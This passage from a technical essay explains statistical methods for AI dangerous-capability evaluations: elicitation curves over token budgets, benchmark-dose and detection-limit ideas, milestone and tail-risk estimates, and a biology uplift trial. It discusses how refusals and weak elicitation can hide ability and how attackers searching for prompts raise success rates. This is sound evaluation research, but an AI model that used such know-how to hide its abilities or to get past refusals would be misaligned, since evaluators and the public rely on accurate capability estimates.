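When the floor and top are both free to vary, the best-fitting curve has a floor of zero, a top of 80%, a midpoint of 10M tokens and a slope of about 2.4. Rounding the slope to 2.5 barely changes the likelihood. That curve predicts 0.8, 8.0, 15.0 and 16.0 successes in 20 runs at the four largest budgets; the evaluator observed 1, 8, 15 and 16. At 1M tokens it predicts a success rate of about 0.3%, or 0.05 successes in 20 runs.

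A wrong assumption about the top of the curve distorts the fit to these data, as the blink did with the observer's data. If the analyst fixes the top at 100%, the slope drops to about 1.3 and the midpoint moves to 18M tokens. Part of that move occurs because the midpoint is now defined as 50% success instead of 40%. But the effort at which the curve predicts 50% success also rises, from 12M to 18M tokens. An assumption about what happens at 100M tokens also raises the predicted success rate at 1M from 0.3% to 2.5%.

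A wrong floor pushes the slope the other way. If the analyst believes the scorer passes 5% of worthless work and fixes the floor at 5%, the lone success at 3M counts as a false pass in the fit. The midpoint barely changes, but the slope increases to more than 4.

The evaluator should therefore leave both parameters free unless there is separate evidence for them, such as the number of options on a multiple-choice test or a manual check of successful runs. Limits on the lapse rate from psychology may be too low for AI agents. Wichmann and Hill restrict it to at most 6%, on the view that an observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or replacing, but an AI agent might fail 20% of long runs because it commits early to a hopeless approach and sticks with it. Imposing the 6% limit on the constructed data would bring back most of the distortion, with a slope of about 1.5 and a midpoint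 of 15M.

### How uncertain the parameters are

One way to put an interval around the slope is to fix it at some value, refit the other parameters, and record how far the log-likelihood falls below its value at the best overall fit. Repeating this over a range of slopes gives the profile likelihood. The 95% interval contains every slope for which the fall is less than 1.92, half the 95% cut-off for a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom.

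| Parameter | Best fit | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (E50) | 10M tokens | 6M to 18M |
| Slope (*h*) | 2.4 | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| Top | 80% | 64% to 97% |

The midpoint is known to within a factor of about two, which would be good enough for many purposes. The slope is much less certain, but the rise is "sudden" by the definition used here at any slope in the interval. About 60% of the rise falls within a tenfold range of effort at a slope of 1.2, and nearly 90% does at 2.5.

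Wichmann and Hill, in *The Psychometric Function II*, use the bootstrap instead. The analyst treats the fitted curve as true, simulates the whole experiment several thousand times, refits the curve to each simulated data set, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the estimates. This avoids the chi-squared approximation, which can be poor in small samples.

In more than 40% of the bootstrap's simulated experiments for the constructed data, none of the 20 runs at 3M succeeds. Those experiments contain no success below 10M, so almost nothing limits the fitted slope, and the bootstrap interval for the slope has no useful upper end. The profile interval stops at 4.8 only because one run at 3M succeeded. If an auditor excluded that run because it used a shortcut, the evidence against an almost vertical rise would be lost.

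### A smooth curve against a hard threshold

The fitted curve never quite reaches zero. A rival model could set the chance of success to zero below 2M tokens and follow the same curve above that. The difference might matter a great deal to a developer who wants to limit users to 1M tokens per run.

The constructed data cannot distinguish the smooth curve from the hard threshold. The chance of seeing no success in the 40 runs at 0.3M and 1M is about 95% under the smooth curve and 100% under the hard threshold. The observed zeros are therefore only 1.05 times as probable under the hard threshold, which is almost no evidence for it. The data also don't favour 2M as the threshold's location, because the evaluator tested nothing between 1M and 3M, and a cut-off anywhere in that gap fits equally well.

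Many more runs at 1M would help. If the true rate is 0.25%, the unrounded value from the smooth curve with a slope of 2.5, the evaluator needs nearly 1,200 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 1M tokens each, those runs would use at most 1.2 billion tokens, less than half of the 2.9 billion that the original 120 runs could have used. One valid success would refute a hard threshold at 2M, but not one at 0.5M.

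If all 1,200 runs failed, the evaluator could reject the smooth curve with a slope of 2.5, but not smooth curves in general. At the lower end of the interval for the slope, the fitted success rate at 1M is about 3%, and 90 runs would probably produce a success. At the upper end, the rate is about 0.002%, and the evaluator would need more than 100,000 runs for a success to be likely.

The choice of formula adds uncertainty. The serial-work example, with its bell curve on a logarithmic axis, predicts nearly the same results as the pharmacologists' curve from 3M upwards. At 1M it predicts a success rate of 0.04%, a seventh of what the pharmacologists' curve predicts. Both curves are smooth, with no hard threshold. Claims about success rates far below the lowest observed success therefore depend mainly on which formula the analyst picked.

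An evaluator can tell from these data that the success rate climbs from a few per cent to about 75% between 3M and 30M tokens, but not whether the rate at 1M is zero, one in 400 or one in 3,000.

### Comparing curves by AICc

A curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit better, so the likelihoods of different curves are not directly comparable. The corrected Akaike information criterion, or AICc, charges for each parameter:

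AICc = 2*k* − 2 ln L + 2*k*(*k* + 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *L* is the highest likelihood the curve can reach, and *n* is the number of observations. A lower score is better. Analysts usually treat a difference of about 2 as weak evidence and one of 7 or more as fairly strong.

| Curve | Parameters | AICc | Predicted success at 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries alone, constant chance per token | 1 | 90.7 | 2.7% |
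| Floor 0, top 100% | 2 | 86.3 | 2.5% |
| Floor 0, top free | 3 | 83.7 | 0.3% |
| The same, with a hard threshold set at 2M in advance | 3 | 83.6 | 0% |
| The same, with the threshold's location counted as a parameter | 4 | 85.7 | 0% |
| Floor and top free | 4 | 85.9 | 0.3% |

The model with retries alone ranks last by a clear margin. The smooth curve and the hard threshold tie if the analyst had a reason to expect a threshold at 2M before looking at the data. If the analyst chose 2M because the zeros stop there, the hard threshold falls 2 points behind, entirely because of the penalty for its extra parameter.

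These scores use *n* = 120, the number of runs, which is reasonable if the runs are independent. But AICc can't compensate for having so few budgets. An analyst who had only the six success rates might use *n* = 6, and the correction would then be so large that the curve with its top at 100% would score best.

Researchers have begun to compare curve forms this way on a large scale. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how well one language model can convey a concept to another through text, using 14 models and 1,270 concepts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. For each concept, they plotted the success rate against an index of model capability and used AICc to choose between a straight line and an S-curve with a free ceiling. Each point is a different model because the horizontal axis is capability, not effort, but the statistical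 problem is the same.

The straight line fit better for 884 concepts, which the paper describes as still rising. For 321 others, the S-curve levelled off at or above a reference score, the one strong models achieved on simple, checkable rules. The whole 95% interval for the ceiling was below the reference score for only 65 concepts. Requiring the whole interval to be below it is a sensible precaution, because a fitted ceiling can easily come out too low by chance. When GPT-5.6, a model far more capable than the original 14, was tested later, all 65 concepts stayed below the reference score.

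The researchers also tested how well the fits predicted new results. They removed the most capable model from each curve, refitted, and predicted the missing result. The median error was 0.051 when they always used the S-curve, 0.062 when they used AICc to choose the form, and 0.075 when they always used a straight line. AICc presumably favored straight lines for some curves that were about to bend, because the bend lay beyond the remaining models. When AICc favors a straight line, it may be only because no one has measured models capable enough to show a bend.

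### Where to put budgets and runs

According to the documentation for Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves in psychology, a free lapse rate is almost impossible to estimate without trials near the top of the curve. In the constructed data, for example, if the evaluator had stopped at 10M tokens, a curve with a top of 50% and a midpoint of 6M would fit the four remaining results almost exactly as well as one with a top of 100% and a midpoint of 12M.

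Testing the top of the curve takes the most tokens. At 300M tokens per run, the fit that levels off at 80% predicts 16 successes in 20 runs, and the fit that levels off at 100% predicts about 19.5, so 20 runs would usually tell them apart. Those runs would use up to 6 billion tokens, twice as many as the whole original experiment.

Estimating the slope takes fewer tokens. An extra 100 runs at 3M would use up to 300M tokens, as many as three runs at 100M. They should produce about nine successes if the slope is 1.5, four if it is 2.5, and probably none if it is 4.8. The evaluator in the example gave every budget the same number of runs. It would have been better to make many more runs at the small budgets near the foot of the rise, add a budget between 3M and 10M, and keep enough long runs to locate the top.

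Evaluators don't know where the foot of the curve is until they have begun. So a practical design starts with a few runs at widely spaced budgets, fits a rough curve, and puts most of the runs at budgets where the curves that remain plausible differ. Evaluators should choose the rule for adding runs beforehand. If they keep adding runs at 1M until the first success and then estimate the success rate as one divided by the number of runs, they will overestimate it on average.

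### The "no observed effect" dose

Toxicologists have studied for decades whether a flat response at low doses means those doses are safe. Regulators traditionally looked for the highest dose at which treated animals in a study were not significantly worse off than untreated ones. They called it the no-observed-effect level, divided it by a safety factor, often 100, and treated the result as an acceptable intake for people.

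Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, pointed out that this rewards bad studies. In his example, treated rats average 18.4 grams of liver fat and untreated rats 15.1, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. With 100 rats per group, the difference is 2.3 standard errors, and the researchers would report an effect. With 25 per group, the same difference is 1.2 standard errors, and the dose could pass as having no effect. A company that tested its product thoroughly would get a stricter limit than one that tested as few animals as the rules allowed.

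The "highest budget with no observed success" has the same defect. It tends to be higher, and so more reassuring, when an evaluator makes fewer runs. Suppose the smooth curve with a slope of 2.5 is true. An evaluator who makes five runs at each budget will most likely report 3M tokens. With 20 runs per budget, 1M and 3M are about equally likely answers, and with 1,000 the answer will usually be 0.3M.

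Animal studies can miss sizeable effects. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the estimated effect at the no-observed-effect level averages close to 10% for yes-or-no outcomes such as the presence of a tumour. The effect can be higher in a single study.

Crump's remedy was the benchmark dose. The researcher chooses a small but measurable increase in harm, such as 10%, fits a curve to all the data, and finds the dose that produces that increase. Regulators then use a lower confidence limit on this dose, which is lower for smaller studies because their intervals are wider. Crump calculated these limits from the likelihood ratio, as in the profile method above, because the usual symmetric intervals were often implausibly narrow at low doses.

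For the constructed data, the fitted curve reaches 10% success at about 4.5M tokens, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 2.5M. An evaluator could report that a budget under 2.5M tokens probably gives a success rate below 10%. This is more useful than "we saw no successes at 1M", because it includes a success rate and a confidence level, and anyone can check whether more runs change it.

Choosing 1% instead of 10%, which might look more cautious, gives an estimate of 1.7M and drops the lower limit to about 0.5M. Those figures come from reading the curve below the range where successes occurred. Crump recommended choosing a level of harm near the bottom of what the experiment could measure, so that the answer would not depend heavily on the choice of formula.

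The method also avoids the dispute over hard thresholds. Some of Crump's curves include a threshold dose below which the chemical has no effect, much like the 2M cut-off. He did not need to know whether such a threshold existed, because curves with and without one give similar doses for a 10% effect.

More and colleagues now recommend averaging over 16 candidate curves, weighted by how well each fits the data and by the analyst's prior assumptions. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, formally disagreed with parts of that guidance. According to meeting minutes published by EFSA (2024), RIVM objected that EFSA's new and previous software gave different estimates of the benchmark dose. Toxicologists have largely agreed to stop treating "no effect seen" as "no effect", but different methods still produce different estimates from the same data.

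### Where effort differs from a dose

An evaluator who sets a budget of 100M tokens controls only how much the model may use, and the model might give up after 2M, whereas a toxicologist controls how much of a chemical an animal receives. Plotting success against tokens actually used doesn't solve the problem, because that number depends partly on how the run went. An agent that is lost may use more tokens than one that has found the way in. The fits above also count runs that reach the limit as failures, even if they were about to succeed.

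An acceptable rate is also harder to choose for an attack than for a toxin, because attackers can retry. A 10% success rate per run gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs, so an evaluator who uses the benchmark-dose method should consider the likely number of attempts when choosing the rate.

The statistics assume that the subjects in a group are exchangeable. Laboratories come close to this by randomly assigning animals of one strain to doses. Repeated runs of one model on one task also come close, if nothing carries over between runs. Benchmark tasks do not, because somebody picked them and they may differ in difficulty by factors of thousands. Kearns had to assume that all questions in a test were equally hard to apply a formula for single questions to average scores.

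Pooling unlike tasks makes intervals too narrow. Five runs on each of four tasks give about as much information on the average success rate as seven independent runs, if results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. Wichmann and Hill recommend checking for more scatter than the binomial formula predicts, although this can also mean that the curve has the wrong shape. Fitting a separate curve to each task, or letting difficulty vary in the model, is better than treating the pool as a single task.

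More and colleagues allow the benchmark-dose method to be used outside toxicology, provided that the response moves in only one direction as the dose increases. Elicitation curves may not meet that condition. An agent with a large budget may overwrite a working solution or lose track of what it has already tried, and extra training can damage an ability as well as bring it out. The four-parameter curve cannot rise and then fall. If it were fitted to results that rise to 80% at 30M tokens and fall to 50% at 100M, it would level off somewhere between the two, and the analyst would report a plateau that the model never had.

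## Floors: when a zero score hides some ability

The flat part of the constructed curve comes from 40 failures in 40 runs. The model may be unable to do the task with 1M tokens or fewer, or it may have some ability that the test could not detect. Sometimes more runs would show which is true. In other cases the problem is in the tasks, the scoring or the equipment, and more runs would only produce more zeros.

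### What a string of failures rules out

Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent. The chance that all *n* runs fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

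For 20 runs, this is 13.9%. The zero at 1M tokens is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in eight.

Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives 15% for 20 runs, which is slightly too high, and 1% for 300 runs, which is almost exact.

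The 20 failures at 0.3M tokens don't lower the upper bound on the success rate at 1M, which stays at 13.9%, because the rate may be lower at 0.3M. If a larger budget never makes success less likely, the failures at 1M are also evidence of a low success rate at 0.3M. All 40 failures then count toward the upper bound at 0.3M, which drops to 7.2%.

These figures are upper limits rather than estimates. On the smooth curve fitted to the constructed data, the rate at 1M is about 0.3%, roughly a fiftieth of the bound. But an evaluator who distrusts the curve has only the bound, which becomes much weaker if attackers can retry. By the same reasoning, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*).

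| Evaluator's runs, all failures | Upper bound, one attempt | Upper bound, 10 attempts | Upper bound, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the attacker makes as many attempts as the evaluator did, the bound is 95%, no matter how many attempts that is. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 58 failed evaluation runs for every attempt the attacker can make.

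### Where floors come from

More runs will reliably fix only one common cause of a floor, which is having too few runs. All-or-nothing scoring of a long task can hide a model's growing reliability at the individual steps even over hundreds of runs, because errors compound and almost no run completes the task.

A set of tasks can also be too hard as a whole. Suppose one model solves each of five tasks once in 1,000 attempts and another solves each once in 100,000. With 20 runs per task, the evaluator will most likely record zero for both, although one model is a hundred times as likely to succeed. Easier tasks of the same kind would distinguish the two models, if skill at the easy tasks carries over to the hard ones.

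On multiple-choice tests, guessing puts the floor above zero. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each will average 25 correct, and will get 33 or more about one time in twenty. A model that can answer ten of the questions and guesses the rest will average 32.5, so about half the time it will score below 33 and look as if it guessed on every question. It would have to be able to answer about 19 questions to score 33 or more 95% of the time.

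A model can score zero because it refuses, even if it has the skill to do the task. If a model refuses nine times in ten and succeeds in half of its remaining runs, its success rate is 5%, and a test of 20 runs will score zero about a third of the time. An attacker who finds a wording that avoids the refusals will succeed half the time. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recommends that evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures, and treat them differently depending on whether more elicitation would easily fix them. By that standard, a refusal is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

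The same goes for broken tools and environments. If a firewall setting on the test machine blocks every route to the target, all the runs fail for one reason. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.3% for 1,000 such failures, but that bound is worthless because the runs amount to a single observation. Evaluators usually find such faults by reading the transcripts of failed runs.

### "Not detected" and "absent"

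Analytical chemists face the same problem when an instrument detects no trace of a substance. In 1968, the chemist Lloyd Currie compared the definitions of "detection limit" then in use. The limits they gave differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account of his work from NIST, the US standards agency. Two laboratories using different definitions could examine the same sample, and only one of them would report finding the substance.

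Currie replaced these definitions with three levels. The critical level is the reading above which a chemist can reliably call the substance detected. The detection limit is the true amount that a chemist can expect, before measuring, to detect. The determination limit is higher still, and is the amount that the method can measure with acceptable precision. Many laboratories now use "limit of blank" for a close relative of the critical level, and "limit of quantification" for the determination limit.

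Chemists set the critical level using blank samples, which contain none of the substance but still give slightly varying readings. *The Limit of Detection*, an article in the chromatography trade magazine LCGC, gives this level as *z*σ₀, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the blank readings and *z* depends on the rate of false alarms the chemist will tolerate. For a rate of 5%, *z* is 1.645. The chemist will miss about half of the samples whose true content equals the critical level, because their readings will fall below it. The detection limit is the true content at which the chemist will miss only 5% of samples, and it is about twice the critical level if readings vary equally at both levels.

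These ideas also apply to runs. If the scorer never passes failed work, the "blank" is always zero, so a single valid success counts as a detection. The detection limit is the lowest success rate that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. For 20 runs that is 13.9%, the same as the upper bound after 20 failures, because both come from the same equation. But the evaluator can calculate the detection limit before making any runs, and so learn that 20 runs are unlikely to reveal a 1% success rate. According to LCGC, the detection limit helps in choosing a method but is not used to decide whether a given reading is a detection.

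An evaluator who follows the chemists would replace "0%" in the constructed table with "not detected; detection limit 14% per run". Measuring a rate takes many more runs than detecting one. Chemists commonly require a standard error no larger than a tenth of the measured value. By that standard, 20 runs are enough to measure only rates above 83%, the determination limit. With 1,000 runs, the detection limit falls to 0.3% and the determination limit to about 9%.

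### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. The most common divides the task into milestones. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measures how often it gets through, and multiplies the results:

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

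Suppose an agent gets through a task's three stages with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, which multiply to a 0.5% success rate on the full task. In 100 full runs, an evaluator would see no successes about 61% of the time, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be 1.4 times the true rate. If the stages are equally long, 100 runs of each stage would require about the same resources. The evaluator would then expect 50, 20 and 5 successes, and the standard error of the estimated full-task rate would be about half the true rate.

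Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method for dangerous-capability evaluations in 2024. Later that year, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested it on ten tasks that agents built on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo could complete often enough for the researchers to measure the true success rate. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate result in the prescribed order, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one task.

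The researchers then counted a run as successful whenever its final answer was right. By this measure, the method consistently underestimated the success rate, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks. On a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the milestone estimate was 39%, but the agent reached the right answer in 79% of full runs. Agents had skipped steps, done them in another order or found routes the researchers had not foreseen, none of which the formula counts. The researchers had deliberately chosen sequential tasks, which suit the method. The underestimate would probably be larger in a real attack, where there are usually several ways in, and underestimating is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test because it makes an agent look less capable than it is.

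The method can also overestimate, depending on the state each stage starts from. Phuong and colleagues used a human-written solution to the earlier stages, whereas Højmark's team sampled from the agent's own successful attempts. On the one task where the method failed under strict grading, only seven of 100 attempts had passed the first milestone, and those seven were of poor quality. The true rate was 1%, but starting the second stage from those seven attempts gave an estimate of 0.1%, and starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%.

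On an elicitation curve, a milestone estimate can also hide how much effort a task requires, unless the evaluator carries over the tokens already spent. If the evaluator gives each of three stages a fresh 1M tokens, the agent has 3M for the whole task. In a real 1M-token run, an agent that needs 900,000 tokens to reach the last stage would have only 100,000 left. If the task requires at least 2M tokens of serial work, the true success rate at 1M is zero, yet each stage may look passable and the product of the stage success rates may be well above zero.

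### When every milestone scores zero

Sometimes the agent fails at every stage as well. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what we can conclude from such a record.

If all four stages have the same success rate *p*, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − *p*)^40, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%. The chance of passing all four stages in one run is then at most 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600. Unequal success rates cannot raise that chance without making the 40 failures less likely than 2.5%. If the 40 failures came from full runs instead, the upper bound on the success rate would be 8.8%. The same number of failures therefore appears about 1,500 times more reassuring when the task is divided into milestones.

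This reassurance covers fewer repeated attempts when the attacker loses less progress after each failure. The paper counts each try at a milestone as one attempt and uses the record to calculate how many attempts the agent could make before the risk of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts by a simple formula and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the limit is ten. Someone who breaks into a network and keeps a working password after a later step fails is closer to the second case.

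These numbers all depend on the assumption that an attempt's chance of success stays below the measured limit whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a shared cause would break this assumption. Suppose that in a small share *r* of cases everything goes right, perhaps because the attacker has found an effective prompt, and otherwise every attempt fails. Each milestone then has a success rate of *r*, and so does the whole task, because the successes all occur together. In that case, the tightest limit that the 40 failures can place on the whole task's success rate is 8.8%, and the factor of 1,500 disappears. The milestone record cannot show which situation applies, or whether the prepared starting points resemble those an agent would reach by itself.

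A related method doesn't require guessing the agent's route. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces milestones with levels of a continuous score. The algorithm draws many samples, discards those with low scores, copies and varies the rest, and repeats with a higher cut-off until it reaches the score that counts as the rare event. Multiplying the shares of samples kept at each level gives the final probability. No successful sample can skip a level, since anything that scores above 90 also scores above 80. But the method needs a score that rises on the way to success, and for a long hacking task, building one may be as hard as choosing milestones.

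### Expert-guided selection

For stages that the agent never passes, Phuong and colleagues proposed using expert help to estimate the success rate. At each step, the model proposes several possible actions, and the evaluator ranks them by how probable the model considers them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action likely to make progress. Picking number *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, which is the same as multiplying the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). If the expert picks the first, first and third suggestions over three steps, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%.

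Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates bore little relation to the true success rates and were too low on every task. One flaw in the formula is that it halves the estimate even when the expert takes the model's first suggestion. A model that proposed a perfect action at each of ten steps would get an estimate of 1/1,024, although it hardly ever fails. The correct weight for an action would be the probability that the model takes it unaided, divided by the probability of that action when the expert chooses. If nearly every suggestion makes progress, that ratio is close to one.

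Expert guidance is still useful for tasks without clear milestones, and it can bring out a rare behaviour that unaided runs would miss. But a guided success shows that the model and the expert can complete the task together, so evaluators must then ask how much of the skill came from the expert.

### The probability of a correct answer

A second approach is to calculate how likely the model is to write a given correct answer. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the evaluator can supply the answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This takes one pass through the model and gives a number above zero even for answers that would appear once in a million samples. The evaluator can watch that number rise while the pass rate is still zero.

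The calculation gives the probability of one exact wording. "The password is in the backup folder" and "look in the backup folder for the password" are equally useful to an intruder, but the first one's probability does not include the second's, so the result is a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer. For long tasks, the limit is so low that it is of little use. A model that gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 99% would write that exact solution about once in 23,000 tries, even if nearly everything it wrote instead worked just as well. Models that reason before answering present a further difficulty, because an answer may be very improbable without the reasoning and almost certain after it.

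One remedy is to measure only the probability of the answer's most informative word, given everything before it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method on requests for dangerous information. The method gives higher probabilities and takes no more computation, but it assumes that the attacker can write the start of the model's answer. Probabilities can also rise for reasons unrelated to skill, as when Du and colleagues' models improved their Brier scores by learning to guess evenly.

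*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) avoids fixing the wording. The researchers alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This is importance sampling, and the expert-guided method lacks this kind of weight. They estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time. The method works best when the two models are similar. If the original model gives some kinds of harmful answers that the altered one rarely gives, the estimate will usually be too low. The weights also multiply from token to token, so they become erratic over an agent's long runs.

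### Extrapolating from the upper tail

Jones and colleagues' own method deals with many different queries. A developer may test 1,000 prompts without getting a harmful answer and then serve millions. Each query has what they call an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour being tested. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but some are far higher than others, and a larger set of queries will contain higher ones. The method uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set.

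The method assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a regular pattern. Write *Q*(*n*) for the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The method assumes −ln *Q*(*n*) is a power law in *n*, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks it by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, or 10^−3, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%, or 10^−2. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2 in size. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the best query in 10,000 will succeed about 4.6% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 13%. In practice, the method fits a line through the ten highest values instead of using two points. The assumption is based on extreme value theory, which predicts this kind of pattern in the largest values of samples from many distributions.

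The researchers tested this on requests concerning 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how effective the best of up to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. The better method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by several orders of magnitude on average. Most of the tests used the probability of one exact answer, so these were errors in very small numbers.

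In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Three in four forecasts were right about whether the best query would succeed more than half the time. These results are encouraging, but the method had some successes to work with. When fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful answer in 100 samples each, the researchers raised the number of samples to 500. This method also has a floor, because a test in which every sample fails leaves no tail to extrapolate from.

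The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Attackers who learn from each refusal and change their approach violate this assumption, and Jones and colleagues leave them out. The experiments extrapolated by no more than three orders of magnitude. The method does not help with the constructed data, because 40 failed runs of a single prompt contain no variation between queries.

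A more direct alternative is to search for prompts that make the model succeed. One success would show that the model can do the task. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such a search shows where a model fails, not how probable those failures are in ordinary use. A search that finds no successes may have missed prompts that would work.

Zero scores complicate estimation even when the analyst pools many problems. Kazdan and colleagues examined an earlier estimator that sorted problems into bins by observed success rate, partly because many had no successes. Because the bins were wider at the low end, the estimates were consistently too low.

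### A randomised trial near the floor

Floors also affect experiments on people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks.

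Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the completion rate to about a quarter, more than doubled it, or done anything in between.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. So few people finished that a doubling would have meant about five more successes, which is hard to tell from luck. The researchers calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

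The result is therefore compatible with the relative benefit the researchers had expected, since 40.4% is 2.15 times 18.8% and the interval extends to 2.62. But it clearly contradicts the absolute rates they had expected. Four successes among 77 people give an upper limit of about 13% for the completion rate, far below 40% and below the 27% that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. The low counts make the ratio between the two groups very uncertain, but they show quite precisely that few beginners could complete the sequence in eight weeks under the trial's conditions, with or without a model.

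Finer scoring produced some evidence that the models helped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people pass through successive steps, and a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. A statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps put the probability of a benefit at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. These results measure progress through a procedure rather than completion, although people who get further may be more likely to finish if they have more time.

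The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The interval makes a very large average benefit unlikely for these people and these models. It is weak evidence of what a skilled user could have achieved, because participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

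One of the core tasks was well above the floor, with success rates of 68.8% in the group with models and 55.3% in the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (*P* = 0.025), though comparing only those who stayed loses some of the protection against bias that randomisation provides. The internet group's success rate also limited how much improvement this task could show, since even a model that helped everyone succeed could have multiplied that rate by no more than 1.8.

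## Ceilings, plateaus and runs cut off by the budget

A test can also miss differences in ability near the top of its range. In the constructed data, 16 of 20 runs succeeded with 100M tokens each, and the fitted curve levels off at 80%. The evidence for that plateau is four failed runs, and the table doesn't show how they ended. The model may have fixed on a hopeless plan each time. The target machine may have started up wrongly, making the task impossible. The scorer may have rejected a valid break-in because it checked for a different route. Or the runs may have been making steady progress when they reached the limit, in which case some would have succeeded with 300M tokens.

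### Runs that stop before the outcome is known

When a budget ends a run, the evaluator knows only that the agent had not succeeded by then. Statisticians call such an observation censored. They developed survival analysis largely for medical studies, in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. The same methods work for AI agents, with success in place of death and tokens in place of time. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) sets the problem up this way, with a time-to-success *T* and a limit *C* for each task. The evaluator observes whichever is smaller.

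The constructed data need no special method because all runs at a given budget had the same limit. Sixteen successes in 20 runs is a fair estimate of the success rate within 100M tokens.

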